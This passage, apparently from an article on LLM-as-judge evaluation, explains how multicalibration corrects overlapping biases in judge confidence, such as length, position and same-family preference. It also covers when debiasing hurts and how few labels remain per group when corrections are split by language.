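These were scores on single items, not choices between two chatbot answers, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same. Disputed items can also make up much of a dataset. Nearly half of the commit messages had scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which the overall agreement figure did not show.

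### Correcting many biases at once

The correction formula adjusts a judge's total, but some uses require better verdicts on individual pairs. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) starts from the judge's confidence that the first answer is better, and treats each bias as an average error in that confidence over a group of pairs. If the judge is 80% confident that the longer answer is better in a set of pairs, but people prefer the longer answer in only 65% of them, the judge has a length bias of 15 points at that level of confidence.

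Lowering the judge's confidence by 15 points on those pairs would remove that bias, but some of the same pairs may also contain an answer from a model in the judge's own family or present the longer answer first. Adjusting for one bias can therefore alter another. Multicalibration solves this by requiring confidence to match the human preference rate in every group at every level of confidence. A typical procedure finds a group with a clear mismatch, adjusts the scores and repeats until all remaining gaps are small. The judge doesn't change, and its verdict on a pair changes only if the adjustment moves its confidence across 50%.

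The method can also correct biases that nobody has listed. It works from a numerical summary of the prompt and answers, so it can find and reduce an error shared by pairs with similar summaries. The paper proves that this correction is incomplete when the summary leaves out relevant information, and that adding a known bias as an explicit group solves the problem for that bias. In tests on five sets of pairwise preferences, the method reduced errors for both listed and unlisted groups and made the judge's choices more accurate.

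Multicalibration adjusts a judge to match what people chose, so it keeps the judge's preference for longer answers to the extent that people share it. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), human quality scores for a set of machine-written summaries rose with length (a correlation of 0.79), and removing the effect of length made it harder to identify the best summaries. The same kind of correction helped on LLMBar, where longer answers don't earn better gold labels.

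A developer could also treat each language as a group, so that the judge's confidence in Korean matches Korean speakers' choices. Kargi and Salinas used French votes for a simpler calibration, with one adjustment for the whole dataset. But finer corrections soon leave too few labels in each group. If a developer divides 400 Korean labels evenly among five levels of confidence and two length groups, each combination has 40 labels, and its human preference rate has a margin of error of about 15 points.
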